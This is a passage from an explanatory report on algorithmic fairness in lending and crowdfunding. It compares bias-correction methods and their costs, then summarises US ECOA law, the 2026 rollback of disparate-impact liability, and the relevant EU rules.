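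The correction also made the gender model's average predictions less accurate, which AUC does not measure. Before the correction, these averages were close to the truth, at 65% for female occupations and 73% for male ones. Afterwards, the model predicted about 70% for both, which is eight points too high for female occupations and three points too low for male ones. Among the loans it would fund, the default rate rose from 26% to 30% for female occupations and fell from 21% to 19% for male ones. A lender that used the corrected scores to price a typical loan to someone in a female occupation would charge about five percentage points less interest than it needed to break even.

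Whether this counts as removing bias depends on what caused the original gap. Fu and colleagues repeated the test using only occupations that were more than 85% or less than 15% female. If gender itself caused the gap, these stricter thresholds should have widened it. Instead, the gap shrank from 15 points to 9, which suggests that a few occupations account for part of it, although chance could also explain the change. The gap between areas grew slightly, from 10 points to 11.

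The method also requires data on each applicant's group, because it ranks applicants within their group. Two applicants with identical finances but from different groups would therefore get different inputs. Fu and colleagues criticise separate cut-offs as possible direct discrimination, but their own method raises much the same legal question.

### Training a model to ignore the group

A developer can instead add a fairness penalty during training, so that the model is trained to minimise (1 − *λ*) × prediction loss + *λ* × gap between groups. The weight *λ* ranges from 0, where only prediction loss counts, to 1, where only the gap counts.

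*From Bias to Balance* (Weng, 2025) tested this kind of penalty on a problem close to equity crowdfunding. The task was to predict whether a software start-up with early funding would, within four years, raise a Series A round, usually its first large investment from venture capital firms. The data covered 9,206 start-ups, some at more than one funding round, and 34% of the cases were successes.

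Weng compared a standard neural network with three alternatives. One left out the founders' region, gender and race. Another penalised gaps in how often the model predicted success. The third, gradient reversal, adds side branches that predict region, gender and race from the network's internal representation of the start-up, and training adjusts that representation to make these predictions less accurate.

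The gaps in the table are average differences between four groups of start-ups, sorted by the share of their founders who are women or who aren't White.

| Method | AUC | Successful start-ups identified | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.823 | 66% | 12.3 points | 11.1 points |
| Leave out region, gender and race | 0.818 | 66% | 10.8 points | 11.2 points |
| Gradient reversal | 0.812 | 60% | 10.1 points | 10.7 points |
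| Penalty | 0.795 | 57% | 7.1 points | 5.0 points |

Leaving out gender, race and region had little effect. The start-up's state, for example, still revealed its region. Gradient reversal had its largest effect on region, probably because the other inputs carried more information about region than about gender or race.

The penalty narrowed the gender and race gaps most, but largely by lowering predictions for the groups the standard model favoured. The chance of a favourable prediction fell from 43% to 31% for start-ups with 25% to 50% female founders, and rose only from 21% to 23% for those with more than 75%. The race gap more than halved, but the chance for start-ups in which more than 75% of the founders weren't White also fell, from 31% to 27%. East Asian start-ups went from the highest rate of any region, 40%, to the lowest, 22%.

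The corrected models are less accurate at predicting what investors did. If investors were prejudiced, some of that loss is intended. Weng suggests that such models could uncover promising start-ups that investors overlook, but data on who received funding can't show how those start-ups would have done with funding.

### Separate cut-offs

A lender that doesn't want to retrain its model can keep the scores and use a different cut-off for each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) tested this on credit scores. Equalized odds reduced the lender's profit by more than twice as much as equal opportunity did, because the lender had to treat every group as imprecisely as the one with the least accurate scores. Equalized odds also made loans slightly harder to get for people in every group who would have repaid.

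Selective labels can make separate cut-offs look fairer than they are. The prejudiced loan officer in the earlier example used a cut-off of 80% for A and 95% for B. If the lender keeps those cut-offs with a new model that can tell the applicants apart, the lender approves every known repayer in both groups, so equal opportunity looks perfect in the data on past loans. But if we include the people the officer refused, the lender approves 70 of the 80 people in A who would repay (88%) and only 38 of the 80 in B (48%).

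*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) proves generally that a correction fitted to prejudiced data can still disadvantage the group it is meant to help. In one of its cases, this happens with any cut-offs that equalise approval rates among people with good outcomes at between 58% and 95% in the training data.

Group-aware models go further and use the trait as an input. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) points out that forbidding this can itself be harmful. In Coots and colleagues' audit, the aware model would have raised approvals of women and lowered approvals of Black applicants. An aware model corrects errors in either direction, so it can improve calibration but does not guarantee more loans.

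### How much profit lenders lose

In *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021) compared eight corrections on seven sets of credit records, the largest with 307,511 applicants. The protected group was people under 25. To calculate profit, they assumed that a repaid loan earns 26.6%, that 55% of defaulters eventually repay everything and that 10% repay nothing. The table shows how six of the corrections changed the results relative to an uncorrected model.

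| Correction | Profit | Gap in approval rates | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting past cases | 23% lower | 66% narrower | 61% narrower |
| Recoding inputs, a relative of Fu and colleagues' method | 11% lower | 5% narrower | 5% narrower |
| Penalty during training | 4% lower | 12% narrower | 9% narrower |
| Favouring the disadvantaged group near the cut-off | 31% lower | 75% narrower | 75% narrower |
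| Adjusting decisions to reach equalized odds | 60% lower | 26% narrower | 11% wider |
| Recalibrating scores separately for each group | 27% lower | 85% wider | 108% wider |

The method designed for equalized odds failed on new applicants, perhaps because people under 25 made up only 2% to 20% of each dataset, too few to set the adjustments reliably. Recalibration widened the other gaps, as might be expected given the conflict between calibration and equal error rates.

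Kozodoi and colleagues then looked at only the best combinations of profit and fairness. Reducing the gap in error rates to below 0.2 cost about 5% of profit, and removing it entirely cost more than 35%. The 5% is encouraging, but a gap of 0.2 is still large. The example lender who approved 88% of repayers in group A and 55% in group B has a gap of 0.3 by the same measure. Kozodoi and colleagues also picked the best combinations by their results on the test data, and a lender has to choose before seeing those results.

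### When approval harms the borrower

Correcting a model can also harm borrowers. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models how a lender's adoption of a fairness rule affects a group's credit scores. Suppose repaying a loan raises someone's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan then raises a borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The table applies this to the 100 applicants in group B, of whom 40 have a repayment probability of at least 0.85 and 60 have a probability of 0.5.

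| Lender's rule | Approvals in B | Average change in B's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone above 0.8 | 40 | Up 14 points |
| Equal approval rates | 80 | Up 4 points |
| Equal opportunity | About 84 | Up 3 points |
| Approve everyone | 100 | Down 1 point |

Both fairness rules leave the group better off than if nobody had borrowed, but worse off than under the profit-seeking rule. With other numbers, either fairness rule can help the group more than the profit-seeking rule does, or lower its average score. Liu and colleagues prove that the profit-seeking rule never lowers the group's average score as long as the ratio of loss from default to gain from repayment is higher for the lender than for the borrower.

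Equal approval rates are most likely to do harm when the group is small, because the lender then finds it cheaper to approve many risky applicants from that group than to refuse many safe applicants from the large one. Equal opportunity can instead reduce lending to a group that contains many very safe and many very risky people. The lender may already approve a larger share of that group's repayers than of the other group's, and equalising the shares then means giving the first group fewer loans.

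Fairness rules are more likely to help if the lender underestimates the group's creditworthiness, because some of the extra loans then go to safe borrowers it had misjudged. The source of the gap therefore matters here too. Liu and colleagues also propose choosing the cut-off that raises the group's scores most, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, the lender would aim to approve people with a repayment probability between two-thirds and 0.8, whom it would otherwise refuse but who gain on average from a loan.

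The model covers one round of lending and assumes that being refused a loan doesn't change an applicant's credit score. A credit score is also only a rough measure of how a loan affects someone, since a borrower who defaults may still have needed the car she bought.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that a fairer cut-off can also benefit the lender later. Suppose a lender earns $250 on a repaid loan and loses $1,000 on a default, so it breaks even on borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying. If repayment raises that chance by five points, to 85%, a second loan to the same person earns $62.50 on average. Four in five borrowers at the break-even point repay their first loan, so approving one earns the lender an average of $50 later. A lender that counts this later profit could lower its cut-off to about 78% without losing money.

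Using credit scores of Black and White Americans, Valdrighi and colleagues found that, once scores had changed after a first round of loans, policies with little or no weight on fairness left the lender worse off and the gap between groups wider than some fairer policy did. The result depends on assumed changes in scores, and the comparison leaves out the lender's losses on that first round. The researchers also warn that a lender's gain doesn't prove that borrowers gained. A lender that measures success by accurate decisions can benefit when borderline borrowers default, because those people then become easier to classify as bad risks.

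### Incentives to build better models

Hardt, Price and Srebro argue that the equal opportunity rule also encourages lenders to invest in better models. A lender seeking only profit may give few loans to a small group with inaccurate scores, because working out who would repay isn't worth the money. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to approve that group more generously until it can tell who would repay, so it bears the cost of the inaccurate scores.

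According to *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), a 2022 paper by Runshan Fu, Manmohan Aseri and others shows that rules requiring equal outcomes can reduce firms' incentives to invest in accuracy and leave everyone worse off, including the protected group.

A rule requiring equal approval rates could discourage a lender from buying better data. Suppose the data would let the lender find ten more safe borrowers in group A, worth $100 each, but the rule would then make it approve ten more people in group B as well. If five of those in B repay, earning the lender $100 each, and five default, costing it $300 each, the lender loses $1,000 on B. That cancels its $1,000 gain on A, so it has no reason to buy the data. The ten safe borrowers in A are then refused, as is anyone in B whom the data would later have identified as safe.

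The effect of better data depends on whether it helps the lender tell likely repayers from likely defaulters in the disadvantaged group. Suppose bank records showed that, of the people in each of groups A and B with an estimated repayment probability of 0.5, half had a probability of 0.85 and half 0.15. With the same cut-off of 0.8, the lender's approvals would rise from 80 to 90 in A and from 40 to 70 in B. It would approve 98% of repayers in A and 93% in B, up from 88% and 55%. The extra loans would be as safe as some it already makes, so the only cost would be the data.

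### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Several models can predict about equally well and still approve different people. A lender can train many models and choose the one with the smallest gap in approval rates between groups, as Upstart's monitor did by dropping variables. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) defines a less discriminatory algorithm as one that can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate on future applicants, with a significantly smaller gap.

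The definition refers to future applicants because results on past data are easy to rig. A rule that approves exactly the past borrowers who repaid, plus every later applicant, is useless, yet it has perfect accuracy on the old records and no gap on the new ones.

Laufer and colleagues tested a simple search in which they retrained each type of model on random resamples of the data or with a different random seed. They drew 100 versions and picked the one with the smallest gap on a separate set of people. They then measured its performance on a third set and repeated the procedure 2,000 times. The table shows the results for the Adult dataset, in which the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Usefulness is the approval rate among people who do earn more than that, minus a weighted approval rate among the others.

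| Type of model | Change in gap | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 4.5 points smaller | No significant change |
| Logistic regression | 1.7 points smaller | 1.9 points lower |
| Random forest, new seeds | 0.6 points smaller | 1.3 points higher |
| Random forest, resampled data | 1.0 point smaller | 1.2 points higher |

The random forest became slightly fairer and slightly more useful. On a German credit dataset with 1,000 people, the search found no reliable reduction in the gap. Its chosen model had the smallest gap on new people in about 1% of the trials, the same rate as picking one of 100 models at random. A small lender may therefore be unable to tell whether a model is fairer or only appeared so by chance.

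A more targeted search can do better than random variation. Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun (2024) use mixed-integer programming, which finds the best solution under exact constraints, to search all linear models for one with a smaller gap while limiting both kinds of error.

Laufer and colleagues find little support for two objections lenders might raise, that a smaller gap always requires less accuracy and that the search is too difficult. In the example with groups A and B, the lender approves 73% of repayers and 20% of defaulters, for a usefulness of 0.53 if the two rates count equally. Their formula shows that some decision rule with no gap could reach 0.88. That rule would require knowing in advance who would repay, so the result shows only that the trade-off isn't mathematically necessary at ordinary levels of accuracy. Finding the model with the smallest gap is computationally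 intractable in general, but a lender with full information about the population can efficiently find a model whose gap is as close to the smallest as the lender likes.

How much accuracy a lender should give up is a matter of judgment. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), lenders commonly accept an alternative model if its accuracy is within one or two percentage points of their current model's, within the current model's margin of error, or better than that of an earlier model they used. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) finds that there is also no agreement on whether an alternative must be "equally effective" or only "comparably effective".

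### Lending to people the model would refuse

None of these corrections solves the selective labels problem. The most direct remedy is to approve a random sample of the applicants the model would refuse, and weight them in training to represent the rest. If the lender approves one in 20 of these applicants, for example, each counts as 20.

On the earlier figures for a $5,000 Prosper loan, the lender gains $1,080 if the borrower repays and loses $2,916 on a typical default. If half of the sampled applicants default, 100 trial loans cost about $92,000 and still leave the estimated default rate uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Trial loans just beyond the cut-off cost much less, about $119 each on average at a 30% default risk, but they provide little information about applicants further away.

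The experiment also harms some borrowers. Valdrighi and colleagues note that learning through random decisions can be ethically troubling, as when bail is granted by coin flip. In the trial above, 50 people who would otherwise have been refused would get a loan they can repay, while 50 would default. Smaller trial loans would limit the debt, though a default could still damage borrowers' credit records. Tracking how refused applicants repay their other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did, avoids this harm but works only for people who have other debts.

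## What does the law require and forbid?

In the United States, some of these corrections are illegal if the lender applies them by race or gender. The main law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974. Congress passed it to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the use of certain consumer rights. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets the detailed rules in Regulation B. The Act covers business and personal loans, and it applies to anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions, including a platform whose model helps a bank decide.

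### Two kinds of discrimination

Disparate treatment means deciding by a protected trait, such as by adding five points to every woman's interest rate. It also includes choosing a neutral input because it stands in for the trait. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, cites grey hair as a proxy for age. Using an input that just happens to correlate with race is not disparate treatment, so the model that Fu and colleagues trained without city or occupation would probably pass, despite its gaps.

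Disparate impact means a neutral rule that burdens a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the lender intended. The Supreme Court first recognised it in 1971, in an employment case called *Griggs v. Duke Power*. From 1977 until July 2026, Regulation B extended it to lending under the name "effects test". A case goes through three steps:

1. The applicant identifies a policy and shows that it causes a gap between groups.
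2. The lender shows that the policy serves a legitimate business need.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need about as well.

In the example with groups A and B, a refused applicant from B could cite the 0.5 adverse impact ratio of the lender's model. The lender would reply that the model predicts repayment accurately. The applicant could then argue that using bank records would raise B's approvals from 40 to 70 without making the loans riskier. Unless the records were expensive, the lender would struggle to justify keeping its old model.

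### Why a more accurate model can be illegal

Coots and colleagues found that a model using race and gender would correct the errors in a platform's risk estimates. A lender that used that model would commit disparate treatment, because ECOA contains no general exemption for accuracy. The Act makes an exception for age, but not for race or sex. A lender may use age in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as it doesn't count old age against an applicant. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) explains that considering age would be disparate treatment without that exception.

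The ban protects individuals from being charged more because of their group's average default rate. Under the aware model, a Black applicant who was certain to repay could pay more because other Black borrowers had defaulted. But the ban also keeps women from getting loans that the aware model would approve.

The same distinction decides which corrections a lender can use:

| Correction | Does the decision use the applicant's own race or sex? | Likely position under ECOA |
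|---|---|---|
| Better data on every applicant | No | Lawful |
| Choosing the model with the smallest gap | No, only the testing does | Generally lawful, but open to challenge |
| Reweighting past cases, or a fairness penalty | No, only the training does | Unsettled |
| Ranking applicants within their own group | Yes | Probably unlawful |
| Separate cut-offs | Yes | Unlawful |
| Group-aware model | Yes | Unlawful |

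The second and third rows are uncertain because a lender could choose a model to change its racial results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates far outscored Black candidates. A lender that picks a model before anyone applies has a stronger defence than New Haven had, since it takes nothing away from a particular person. The lender could once also argue that it was avoiding disparate-impact liability, but that argument is weaker now that federal agencies deny such liability exists.

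### Reasons for refusal, and records of race

A lender that refuses an application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days and give the specific main reasons, or explain how to request them. Telling the applicant that their score was too low isn't enough. The unreliable explanations that AlMarri and colleagues got from language models wouldn't meet this requirement.

Regulation B also bars lenders from asking about race or sex, with limited exceptions. Mortgage lenders must record both so that regulators can check for discrimination, and other lenders may ask in order to test their own lending for it. Fu and colleagues' correction would therefore be hard to use even if it were lawful, because the lender would have to know every applicant's group.

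Lenders and auditors use BISG to estimate race. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, counts it among the "dodgy" methods that disparate-impact cases encourage. The errors described earlier partly support this criticism, but auditors would need BISG less if lenders could record race.

### What changed in 2026

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The main decisions on credit followed in 2026:

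| Date | Agency | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | CFPB | Removed the effects test from Regulation B, from 21 July |
| 12 June | Justice Department | Advised the FTC that ECOA covers only intentional discrimination |
| 17 June | CFPB | Withdrew its 2020 opinion on special purpose credit programs |
| 7 August | FTC | Stopped bringing disparate-impact cases |
| 25 August | Seven agencies | Withdrew 2022 guidance that encouraged such programs |

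The CFPB mainly argues that ECOA's wording, unlike that of the employment and housing laws, does not refer to effects. The employment law in *Griggs* forbids actions that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker because of race, and the Fair Housing Act forbids making a home "otherwise" unavailable. ECOA only forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" a trait, and the 1977 rule relied on congressional committee reports, not on the Act's text. The CFPB adds that fear of liability may push lenders to weigh race or deter them from trying new models.

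The FTC goes further in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, arguing that almost every policy affects some groups differently, so regulators can choose whom to pursue, and that a business can reliably protect itself only by balancing its results by race. Groups A and B show that a large gap can indeed arise without prejudice, but under the three-step test, a gap alone doesn't make a lender liable. The FTC replies that the business-need defence offers little protection in practice. According to the FTC, the vote was 2–0, and the agency will continue to bring disparate-treatment cases under ECOA. It also eased the terms of three earlier settlements involving car dealers.

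Critics dispute both the CFPB's reading of the law and the likely effects. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the nonprofit National Consumer Law Center, points out that regulators and courts had accepted disparate impact in lending for about 50 years. A 1976 Senate report said courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. Commenters also argued to the CFPB that intent is especially hard to prove when a model makes the decision. The CFPB replied that the gap in protection follows from the words Congress chose.

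The critics' best legal argument comes from another part of the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in home loans "because of" race. That part doesn't mention effects, but in 2015 the Supreme Court read it as covering disparate impact. The CFPB answers that it also contains an exemption for property appraisers, which would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination, and that ECOA has no similar exemption. The distinction is reasonable, but it gives two lending laws different meanings despite their very similar wording.

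In 2018, the Office of Legal Counsel informally advised that ECOA could reasonably be read to cover disparate impact. The office now says it was answering a different question, because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, so judges must now decide for themselves what ECOA means, whatever the CFPB has concluded.

### Loans reserved for a disadvantaged group

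ECOA allows special purpose credit programs, which can reserve loans for people who would otherwise struggle to borrow. The CFPB's 2020 opinion explained how companies could base such programs on race or sex. The April rule now bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. To base a program on another protected trait, these lenders must show that they would refuse the participants ordinary credit because of that trait.

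The CFPB explains in *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B); Special Purpose Credit Programs; Rescission* (2026) that the old opinion contradicted the new rule and raised constitutional problems by encouraging companies to lend by race. The agency had found no evidence that programs based on traits such as race were still needed. NCLC objects that the new rule's conditions make company programs practically impossible, although Congress expressly allowed them.

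In August, the seven agencies withdrew Biden-era credit guidance (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*), which removed further official support. Some banks had already ended their programs (Place, 2026, *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban*). The April rule didn't change the conditions for nonprofit lenders, so an organisation like Kiva has more freedom here than Upstart.

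### What borrowers and states can still do

Borrowers can still sue under ECOA for disparate impact, but they must persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. Two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims with little analysis, and two others have assumed without deciding that the Act allows them.

The Fair Housing Act offers a stronger basis for disparate-impact claims. It covers mortgages and, as NCLC notes, other loans to improve or maintain a home. Someone who borrows $10,000 from a platform to repair a roof may therefore have a claim that someone who borrows to pay off a credit card lacks. Many states also have their own credit discrimination laws, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that its law can cover unintended effects. One industry commenter told the CFPB that, because of these laws, lenders would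 still have to consider how their neutral policies affect different groups.

Two nonprofits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, and two companies that provide statistical analysis and software, BLDS and SolasAI, are also suing over the CFPB's rule itself, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). Their lawyers include Relman Colfax, the firm that monitored Upstart. They argue that the rule contradicts ECOA and that the CFPB adopted it improperly, for example by allowing only 32 days for comments. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments are scheduled into December 2026.

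In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. She alleged that Earnest's model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The complaint against Upstart was similar. She also alleged that Earnest automatically refused applicants without at least a green card and gave some people inaccurate reasons for refusal. Earnest agreed to test its models and oversee them more closely. Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether the college variable was illegal.

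California may follow by stepping up enforcement against discrimination in lending and housing. By 3 September 2026, its legislature had passed a bill to let the state do so, according to *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026). The bill still needed the governor's approval at that point.

### The European Union

The EU regulates the scoring software as well as the lender's decision. Its AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers must examine their data for bias, document the system and allow for human oversight. Many lenders must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

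The AI Act also lets developers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. American lenders making personal loans have no such general permission. The Act's high-risk class covers credit scores for people, not companies, and a prediction of whether a Kickstarter project will reach its goal isn't a credit score.

The EU's crowdfunding regulation of 2020 covers platforms where investors lend to businesses or buy stakes in them, for offers of up to €5 million a year. A platform that scores projects or suggests prices must describe its method. If it sets the price of a loan, it must first assess the risk of default. Lending platforms must also publish their default rates every year. Investors can use these rates to check whether the scores are too optimistic, but the regulation doesn't require platforms to compare groups of borrowers.

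Personal loans come under a consumer credit directive whose rules apply from 20 November 2026. Lenders must judge applicants on relevant financial information and may not use data from social networks or sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. After an automated assessment, an applicant can ask for an explanation and a human review. A lender could find it hard to justify using the "digital footprint" of device types and email providers described earlier, even though it predicts default. The directive covers lenders acting in the course of business, so loans that private individuals make to each other through a platform can fall outside it.

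EU equality law also forbids unjustified indirect discrimination by ethnic origin or sex in services offered to the public, including credit. This prohibition is close to the disparate-impact rule that American agencies have abandoned.

### Pledges, donations and rankings

ECOA doesn't cover a Kickstarter pledge or a GoFundMe donation, because neither is credit. Section 1981, a US law from 1866, gives people of every race the same right to make contracts. A backer who refused to buy a Black creator's board game because of her race might violate it, but it would be hard to prove why one visitor among thousands didn't pledge. Section 1981 is even less likely to apply to a donation, which is a gift. Loans on Prosper were credit, but ECOA probably didn't cover someone who made a few small loans as a hobby in its early auctions, where lenders could see photographs.

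A platform's ranking is easier to challenge, because a single company controls it. From 2022, the FTC's majority argued that a general ban on "unfair" business practices also covered discrimination, including unintended discrimination, in any industry. That theory might have let the agency challenge a recommender that hid minority creators' projects. But the agency used it in only a few cases, mostly against car dealers, and no court ruled on it. The FTC dropped the theory in August 2026, pointing out that the law lists no protected groups and doesn't explain when a difference in treatment is justified. These are strong objections to using a consumer-protection law against discrimination.

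Some state laws go further than federal law. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act forbids intentional discrimination by businesses of every kind. In 2023 a state appeals court allowed a woman to sue Facebook under the act. She said its advertising tools kept insurance offers from women and older people. A creator might bring a similar case against a platform that used race or gender to rank projects, but probably not over an unintended gap between groups.

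The same laws can limit attempts to help a group. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked the venture capital firm Fearless Fund's grant contest for Black women business owners because the contest probably violated Section 1981. A platform that moved projects up its list because of the creator's race could face a similar claim. Kiva's spotlight row avoids this problem by choosing loans at risk of going unfunded.

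In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any options users have to change them. A creator can therefore learn roughly why her project ranks low, but the Act gives her no right to equal exposure.
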